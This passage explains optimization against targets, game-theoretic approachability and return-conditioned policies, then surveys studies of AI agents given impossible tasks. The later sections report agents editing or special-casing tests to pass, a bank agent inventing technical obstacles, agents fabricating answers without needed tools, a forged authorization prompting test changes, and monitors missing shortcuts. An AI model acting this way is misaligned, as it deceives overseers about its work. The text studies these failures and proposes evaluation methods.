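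The proportional solution is monotonic, but it can be wasteful. *Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* (1994) points out that it does not always exhaust the possible gains, and proposes extensions that do. In the earlier example, two departments share 200 and only the third can use a separate grant of 200. If each department claims 200 and gets nothing without an agreement, the proportional solution is $(100, 100, 100)$, which leaves 100 of the grant unused. An extended solution gives $(100, 100, 200)$. But if the treasurer may also move grant money to the first two departments, the extended solution gives each department 133. The third department loses 67 because the options have grown, which violates monotonicity.

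Partners can gain by exaggerating their claims here too. If the first partner claims 12 instead of 8, the solution moves from $(6, 3)$ to $(7.2, 2.4)$. Lombardi and Yoshihara's version limits the exaggeration by capping each claim at the most that partner could get by themselves, which is 12 for the first partner and 6 for the second. If everyone claims the maximum, the claims point is the ideal point.

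### Opponents who can keep the average away

Claimants distort the target, but an opponent can also interfere with the outcome. For example, a goalkeeper might want to save at least 75 percent of penalties. The striker shoots left or right, the goalkeeper dives left or right at the same moment, and he saves the shot if he guesses correctly. If the striker chooses sides by tossing a coin, the goalkeeper saves about half the shots whatever he does.

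In 1956 the mathematician David Blackwell worked out which targets a player can secure in such games when the outcome of each round is a list of values. A target set $C$ is *approachable* if the player has a strategy that brings the average outcome closer and closer to $C$, whatever the opponent does. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the player and the opponent choose their actions, and let $r(x, y)$ be the expected outcome. If $C$ is convex and closed, it is approachable exactly when

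$$\text{for every } y \text{ there is some } x \text{ with } r(x, y) \in C.$$

The goalkeeper's target fails this test when $y$ is a coin toss. A target of 50 percent passes, because for any $y$ the goalkeeper could dive towards the side the striker favors. If a target passes, the player can guarantee reaching it without knowing $y$, even though the test only covers what he could do if he knew it.

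Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2018), in *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring*, describe the strategy. After $n$ rounds, let $a_n$ be the average outcome and $p$ its projection onto $C$. The plane through $p$ at right angles to the line from $a_n$ to $p$ separates $a_n$ from $C$. If $C$ is approachable, the player has a choice of $x$ that keeps the next expected outcome $r$ on the same side as $C$, whatever the opponent does. Then $(a_n - p)\cdot(r - p) \le 0$, and if we count expected outcomes,

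$$(n+1)^2\,|a_{n+1} - p|^2 \le n^2\,|a_n - p|^2 + |r - p|^2.$$

The squared distance multiplied by $n^2$ therefore grows by at most a constant per round, so the distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

When $C$ is not approachable, the player can enlarge $C$ by just enough to cover the worst case. The necessary margin is the largest distance from $C$ that some $y$ can force on the player, even if the player knows $y$. For the goalkeeper, this margin is 25 percentage points.

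### Judging the miss by hindsight

The worst case is a low standard if the opponent plays badly. Against a striker who shot left 60 percent of the time, always diving left would have missed the target by only 15 points. In *Approachability in Unknown Games*, Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2016) ask whether a player can always get as close to the target as the best fixed $x$ would have in hindsight. The goalkeeper can do this in the long run. When there is a single quantity to maximize, algorithms that minimize *regret*, the gap between a player's result and that of the best fixed choice, achieve it.

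In general it is impossible, and one of their counterexamples needs only two actions. The player wants an average payoff of exactly zero, and the opponent sets the payoffs as follows:

| | First 1,000 rounds | Next 1,000 rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

During the first phase, a player who mixes the actions equally gets an average of zero. A strategy that meets the hindsight standard must also reach an average of zero, because the opponent might never change. Once it does, the opponent switches to the second phase, where every action gives 1. After 2,000 rounds the player's average is 1/2, although playing A throughout would have given exactly zero.

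The player could have prepared for the switch by playing only A from the start, but if the switch had never come, the average would have stayed at −1. The opponent can repeat this with longer and longer phases, so the gap keeps returning. In another example, the player wants to keep the larger of two average costs low. The opponent can hold it at about 3.5 or more, even though one fixed action would have kept it at 2.5.

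Mannor and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal. The player adopts a *response function*, which assigns a choice of $x$ to any list of average payoffs. The player is compared with someone who divides the history into stretches, knows each stretch's average payoffs in advance, and responds to each separately. The player must do as well as this person would under the least favorable division. In the table, responding to each phase separately gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second, or 1/2 overall, which the player can match.

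An older relaxation averages the distances of the stretches from the target, so misses in opposite directions add up. If both actions yield 1 in half the rounds and −1 in the other half, it permits a final miss of 1. The new goal averages the outcomes first, so opposite misses can cancel, and it permits a miss of only 1/3 when the response function picks the mixture closest to zero. Mixing the actions equally in every round has a better guarantee in this example, where it gives an average of zero, and one at least as good for any sequence of payoffs. Mannor and colleagues do not settle which response function is best in general.

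Their strategy works in episodes of 1, 2, 3 and more rounds:

1. At the start of an episode, add up the outcomes so far and subtract what the response function would have produced in each past episode.
2. During the episode, score each action by how much its outcomes reduce this difference, and choose actions with a regret-minimizing algorithm.

The player learns the right response to an episode only after the episode ends. But within the episode, the algorithm does almost as well as any fixed choice, including that response, so the accumulated difference grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The player approaches the goal at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$. In return, the player doesn't need to know the possible payoffs or compute a projection onto the target.

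A player can therefore steer towards a target without ever finding out whether it was approachable. Mannor and colleagues note that deciding this is NP-hard, even when the target is a single point and the game is fully known, and that none of these strategies reveals the answer afterwards.

### Agents that keep heading for the goal

Other players can affect whether an agent reaches its target even if they aren't hostile. In a social dilemma they pursue their own interests, and an agent that refuses to change course can alter what is best for them. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, model "willed" agents, which always take the action that minimizes the expected distance to a goal, no matter what they lose by it. Such an agent gets stuck when no action of its own would bring it closer. This can happen before it reaches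 the goal if the next step needs the other players' help.

Huang and colleagues first consider a very large population in which some agents are committed to cooperating and the rest switch to whatever pays better. How the others react to the committed agents depends on the game:

- In the *Stag Hunt*, cooperating pays only if enough others do it too. Suppose the tipping point is 40 percent. If 50 percent are committed, everyone else joins them. If only 30 percent are committed and the others start out defecting, the committed agents stay stuck until random fluctuations carry the total past 40 percent. The expected wait falls steeply as their number grows.
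- In the *Snowdrift* game, people want the road cleared but would rather let others shovel. If 60 percent would shovel anyway, a committed 20 percent changes nothing, because the others shovel correspondingly less. If 70 percent are committed, nobody else shovels.
- In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, defecting always pays more. All the others defect and exploit the committed agents.

Agents committed to defecting can also block the goal. If they make up 70 percent of the Stag Hunt population, cooperation can never reach the tipping point, so the committed cooperators stay stuck.

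The team also simulated a Stag Hunt on a 20-by-20 grid. An agent could catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, or help to catch a stag for a share of 5 if enough hunters met at the same place. Some agents were committed to hunting stags, while the others inferred their neighbors' goals from their movements and planned accordingly. When a stag required two hunters, committed hunters lowered the group's payoff, because the others could coordinate without them. When it required three or four, a few committed hunters raised the payoff but too many lowered it. With five or six required, each additional committed hunter raised the payoff. With seven or more, the payoff improved only once the number of committed hunters reached a critical mass.

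Commitment helped the group succeed but often left the committed hunters themselves worse off. In another simulation, hunters could give up their commitment partway through. Those who held on longest earned less than the most flexible hunters at most difficulty levels.

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents who stop reconsidering can outperform those who replan constantly, but their results support this only when the stag is valuable enough. In a test where agents chose their own prey and a stag required four hunters, they compared planning once at the start with replanning at every step. When each hunter's share of a stag was 50, planning once gave a normalized group payoff of 0.78 and constant replanning gave 0.72. When the share was 10, planning once gave 0.51 and constant replanning gave 0.61, which was better than every form of commitment they tried.

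## Testing what a trained agent does with an impossible request

The optimizer follows a stated rule, so anyone who knows the requests, the budget and the measure of shortfall can work out the treasurer's division in advance. A trained neural network that receives its target as an input has no such rule, because training adjusts it until it responds well to requests like those in its training data. Its response to a very different request may not minimize any distance, so someone has to make the request and measure the response.

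### Policies that take the desired reward as an input

The simplest agents of this kind receive a number as their target. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) started with recorded episodes of video games and simulated robots, some good and some bad. For each step, they calculated the *return-to-go*, the total reward still to come in that episode. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from recent states, actions and returns-to-go. To use the network, an operator enters a target for the total reward. The network outputs the kind of action that went with such a total in the data, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the agent earns it.

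Training penalizes the network for predicting the wrong action. It never compares the total requested with the total achieved, so it does not determine what the network should do if the operator asks for 900 when the best recorded episode earned 90.

Chen and colleagues tested a wide range of requests and found that the requested and achieved totals were highly correlated on every task. On some, such as the game Pong, they matched almost perfectly. In the game Seaquest, the operator could usefully request more than the best recorded episode had earned, so the network can sometimes extrapolate. A request beyond the data may therefore be achievable, but the network cannot distinguish such a request from an impossible one.

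Later tests were less encouraging. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) made excessive requests of a simulated walking robot controlled by a simpler network. Performance held steady with good training data, but with low-quality data it dropped quickly once the request passed a certain point. The Decision Transformer was more stable, and the paper's hypothesis is that the model's architecture lets it ignore the request. When the researchers merged the request with the description of the state, so that the network could no longer ignore it, performance again fell quickly. An agent that stays steady under an impossible request may therefore be ignoring all requests.

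Even an attainable request can cause trouble if it is new. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, construct a task with two steps, each offering a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0. The data contain two episodes:

| First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|
| bad | good | 1 |
| good | bad | 1 |

Taking the good action twice would earn 2, but no recorded episode does so. Both episodes begin with a return-to-go of 1, so a network asked for 1 learns to start with either action equally often. Zhou and colleagues assume that the network handles a new request by blending its responses to the requests it was trained on in the same state. In the first state, the only such request is 1, so when asked for 2, the network still starts with the bad action half the time and earns at most 1.5 on average. Under the same assumption, it also starts with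 the bad action half the time when asked for an impossible 3, whereas an optimizer minimizing the distance between its return and 3 would take the good action twice.

Real networks may not generalize in exactly this way, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in a maze. Their data combined a detour that reached the goal with a trip that stopped partway along the direct route. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, below the best recorded episode's score of 71.8. Their own method, which learned a model of the maze and then used it to generate better episodes to imitate, averaged 91.5.

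A different problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a sure 60 and a 10 percent chance of 100 with nothing otherwise. The agent gambled in every recorded episode that earned 100, so a policy asked for 100 learns to gamble, although the gamble is worth only 10 on average. The policy behaves like an optimizer with a hit-or-miss measure, even though nobody chose that measure. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the definition of success used to select behavior and the objective used to judge it.

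Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that training does not constrain what these policies do when the request is far above anything in the data. It is safer to choose a request within the range the data support. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) found that higher requests generally improved performance within a reasonable range, but that extreme ones could hurt it.

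### Coding tasks with contradictory tests

A language-model agent receives its target in words and acts through tools, for example by editing files and running programs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured what such agents do when a coding task has no honest solution. The researchers took programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, two existing benchmarks. Each task has a written specification and a set of automatic tests. In one version of each task, the researchers changed the expected result of one test so that it contradicted the specification. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

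Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that passes all the tests must have violated the specification, for example by altering a test or by writing code that treats the test as a special case. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents take a shortcut, but not why they do. Some agents may have misunderstood the task.

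OpenAI's GPT-5 took a shortcut in 76 percent of the repairs with one altered test, but in only 2.9 percent of the corresponding puzzles. The table gives rates for the version with two contradictory tests:

| Task and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Repairs, looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Repairs, strict instructions, option to stop | 9% | 12% | much smaller effect |
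| Puzzles, loosest instructions | 92% | over 85% | – |
| Puzzles, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | – |

The loosest instructions asked agents to implement the specification and pass all tests without modifying them. Dropping the words about passing all tests made little difference, since GPT-5 and o3 still took shortcuts in over 85 percent of the puzzles. Explicitly telling agents to stop and point out the flaw reduced the shortcuts. On ordinary puzzles, the choice of instructions made no statistically significant difference to performance.

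The option to stop changed the procedure as well as the wording, because it let an agent that recognized the contradiction end the task at once by flagging it for a human. Otherwise, the agent had to keep submitting work and receiving reports of failed tests. Repeated feedback seems to encourage shortcuts. Across all the models tested, allowing several submissions raised the rate of shortcuts on impossible repairs from 33 to 38 percent and the rate of honest success on ordinary ones from 80 to 83 percent.

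More capable models generally took more shortcuts, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 took fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7. Hiding the tests reduced shortcuts to nearly zero but also reduced success on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved that success and stopped agents from altering the tests, but agents could still take other shortcuts.

### Recognizing that a tool is missing

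A task can also be impossible because the agent lacks a tool it needs. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 such tasks from four benchmarks. They had three strong models complete the original tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7 percent were impossible. The rest could still be completed with another tool.

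The instructions told each agent to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to answer with a stop signal if it was not. The table shows how often six of the nine models continued anyway, with their success rates on the original tasks for comparison:

| Model | Continued on impossible tasks | Succeeded on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
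| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

The other three were also Qwen3.5 models, and they continued between 48.9 and 61.1 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best success rate but missed more than half of the impossible tasks, so success on possible tasks is a poor predictor of whether an agent will notice an impossible one. Agents that continued also processed about two to five times as much text as agents that stopped.

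Models continued with impossible tasks much less often when one model planned the task and another carried out the plan. These pairs continued in only 2.6 to 19.6 percent of cases, depending on the models. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8 percent of the impossible tasks when working alone, but on 2.6 percent when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the required tools before acting reveals that one is missing. But a pair that always stopped would score zero on this measure, so the low rates are an improvement only if the pair still attempts the tasks it can do.

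The study also examined 100 cases in which an agent continued and produced an answer. In 91 of them, the agent had called none of the required tools. Cheng and colleagues describe these answers as correct and suspect that the models had memorized them from public benchmarks. However, their counts of "correctly completed" impossible tasks equal their counts of all tasks on which the agent continued, so it is unclear how many answers were right and how many the agents made up.

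### Inventing an obstacle

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, directly studied how an agent makes things up, using a simulated bank agent based on the older model GPT-4o. The agent had to help customers with their bills, but it had no access to billing data and was not allowed to leave its role or reveal its rules. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then added instructions in stages, and the later ones ruled out honest ways to avoid the request, such as admitting to being an AI or citing a policy.

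At the first four levels of pressure, the agent invented nothing in 360 turns. It broke other rules instead, revealing data from its instructions 62 times and dropping its role 26 times. At the fifth level, it cited "audit restrictions" that its instructions did not mention, which the researchers considered borderline and did not count. They then ran eight sessions of 60 turns at two higher levels. In six of these, the agent blamed invented technical problems, such as a delayed transfer between two computer systems. It first did so between turns 11 and 32, and did so in 1 to 30 turns per session.

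The agent used correct billing data when the researchers supplied it before the agent had invented anything. It ignored the data in the four trials where it had already invented obstacles in two or more turns at the higher pressure levels, or three or more at the lower one. Each condition had only one trial, so the point at which correction stops working is uncertain.

If all the rules are strict, the bank agent has to break at least one, and the operator did not say which. GPT-4o broke confidentiality or left its role when it could, and in most of the longer sessions it was dishonest once it had no other option. An operator who ranked honesty above staying in role would have specified a different result, but only a test could show whether the agent complied.

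The instructions also make the result hard to generalize. One early level permitted "plausible explanations", another hinted at invented obstacles, and the later levels built on both. The sessions therefore do not measure how often an agent would invent an obstacle without such encouragement.

### Persist, stop or escalate

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven repair tasks from ImpossibleBench. Each task contained a real bug that the agent could fix and a pair of tests that no honest repair could satisfy. The agent could continue, ask for clarification, escalate to a human, defer, refuse or stop. Zhang recorded whether the agent violated its instructions by altering the tests.

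In some runs, a message reported that another agent had altered the tests, with or without being punished for it. In others, a forged message claimed that a human had authorized the change. Across all instructions and tools, no agent altered the tests in the 150 runs without the forged message, while agents altered them in 3 of the 52 runs with it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so once but undid the change on its next turn.

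The models differed more in how they ended a task. Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in all 53 runs under Zhang's own strict instructions. Under wording taken from ImpossibleBench, which tells the agent to stop if a test is flawed, it escalated in only 6 of 28 runs and mostly just stopped in the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol usually carried on with the repair and then stopped, and it rarely escalated under either wording. An operator can mistake an agent that stops without explanation for one that has finished.

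These results are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 54 percent in ImpossibleBench, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has nearly disappeared. Zhang's agents learned of the contradiction at the start, while those in ImpossibleBench had to discover it. Zhang also counted only changes to the tests, not other shortcuts an agent might take in its own code. And each combination of model, message and instructions had only two to seven runs. Even if an agent's true rate of altering tests were 20 percent, seven runs would include no such case about a fifth of the time.

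### What a scoring rule rewards

The agents in these studies fell short in several ways. Some reported the problem, some did the part that was possible, some passed the check without serving its purpose, and some made things up. Suppose a repair has ten tests, all failing at first, and an honest repair can pass nine. Four scoring rules would grade the agents as follows:

| What the agent does | All tests must pass | Share of tests passed | Grader believes any claim of success | Credit for a correct report |
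|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the contradiction and changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes the honest repair and reports the rest | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes all ten by a shortcut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes nothing and claims success | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring every test to pass is a hit-or-miss measure. Such a measure made every option tie for the households whose savings goal was impossible. Here the honest options tie at zero, and only the shortcut scores higher. Scoring by the share of tests passed ranks the useful repair above doing nothing, but still ranks the shortcut first. Cheng and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mostly reward persistence and completed tasks. A developer who trains an agent on such scores rewards it for hiding how far it is from the target.

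Giving credit for a correct report fixes this but creates a temptation to give up. Let $q$ be the probability that a task is impossible and $p$ the agent's chance of solving it if it is possible. Solving the task earns 1, correctly reporting that it is impossible earns 1, and wrongly reporting this costs $d$. An honest attempt is worth $(1-q)p$ on average, and a report is worth $q - (1-q)d$. Reporting is better when

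$$q > \frac{p+d}{1+p+d}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and no penalty for false reports, an agent does best to report a task as impossible when the chance that it is impossible is more than one third. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 60 percent. If correct reports earn no credit, trying is never worse than reporting, even when the task is almost certainly impossible.

The last column also assumes that the grader recognizes shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues had language models read records of successful shortcuts, and these monitors detected 86 to 89 percent on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on the repairs. One monitor missed a shortcut that the agent had justified as preserving compatibility with older software. Imperfect detection can still make a shortcut worth less than a correct report. If a grader catches half the shortcuts and an undetected one earns 1, a shortcut earns 0.5 on average.

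### How far contrived tasks mislead

Ordinary users rarely plant contradictions in their own tests or spend 60 turns trapping a bank agent. Such tasks provoke behavior that would otherwise be rare, so they don't show how often it occurs in everyday use. GPT-5's rate of this behavior on the same puzzles ranged from 1 to 92 percent depending on a few sentences of instructions, so it has no single rate. The frequency in everyday use also depends on how many tasks are impossible. If 2 percent are, and an agent takes a shortcut in half of those, the problem affects 1 percent of all tasks.

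Rodríguez and colleagues reply that the conditions in their test are ordinary, since companies do tell agents to stay in role and protect data, and databases do fail. They concede that real conversations may be too short for the agent to start making things up. Zhong and colleagues have stronger evidence that agents also take shortcuts on solvable tasks. They read some of the records that monitors had flagged on the original, solvable benchmarks, and most contained shortcuts.

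Some features of these tests also make agents look better than they would in ordinary use. Cheng's agents had instructions to check feasibility first, Zhang's had information about the contradiction, and the main ImpossibleBench results used strict wording that Zhong and colleagues had refined to discourage shortcuts. Few users write such instructions. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models and instructions under the same conditions than for predicting how often a deployed agent will misbehave.

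### A test procedure

Someone who has to predict what a particular agent will do can run a small version of these studies on tasks from that agent's work.

1. Make impossible versions of tasks that the agent can already do, by removing a necessary tool or adding a contradictory requirement. Keep the originals in the test, so that an agent that always gives up scores badly, and have a person confirm that the altered tasks really are impossible.
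2. Decide on the scores beforehand. Give credit for saying that the task is impossible and why, and for any honest partial work. Penalize false reports of impossibility, and judge what the agent did from records of its actions as well as from its own account.
3. Vary the wording, from a bare request to an explicit instruction to stop if something is wrong. Run each version with and without a way to hand the task to a human, and repeat it often enough to detect behavior that appears in only one run in ten. With 30 runs, the chance of missing it entirely is about 4 percent.

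To test a policy that takes a number as its target, the operator can raise that number step by step past the best result in the training data and record what the policy achieves at each level. The results apply only to the version tested, so the operator should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.
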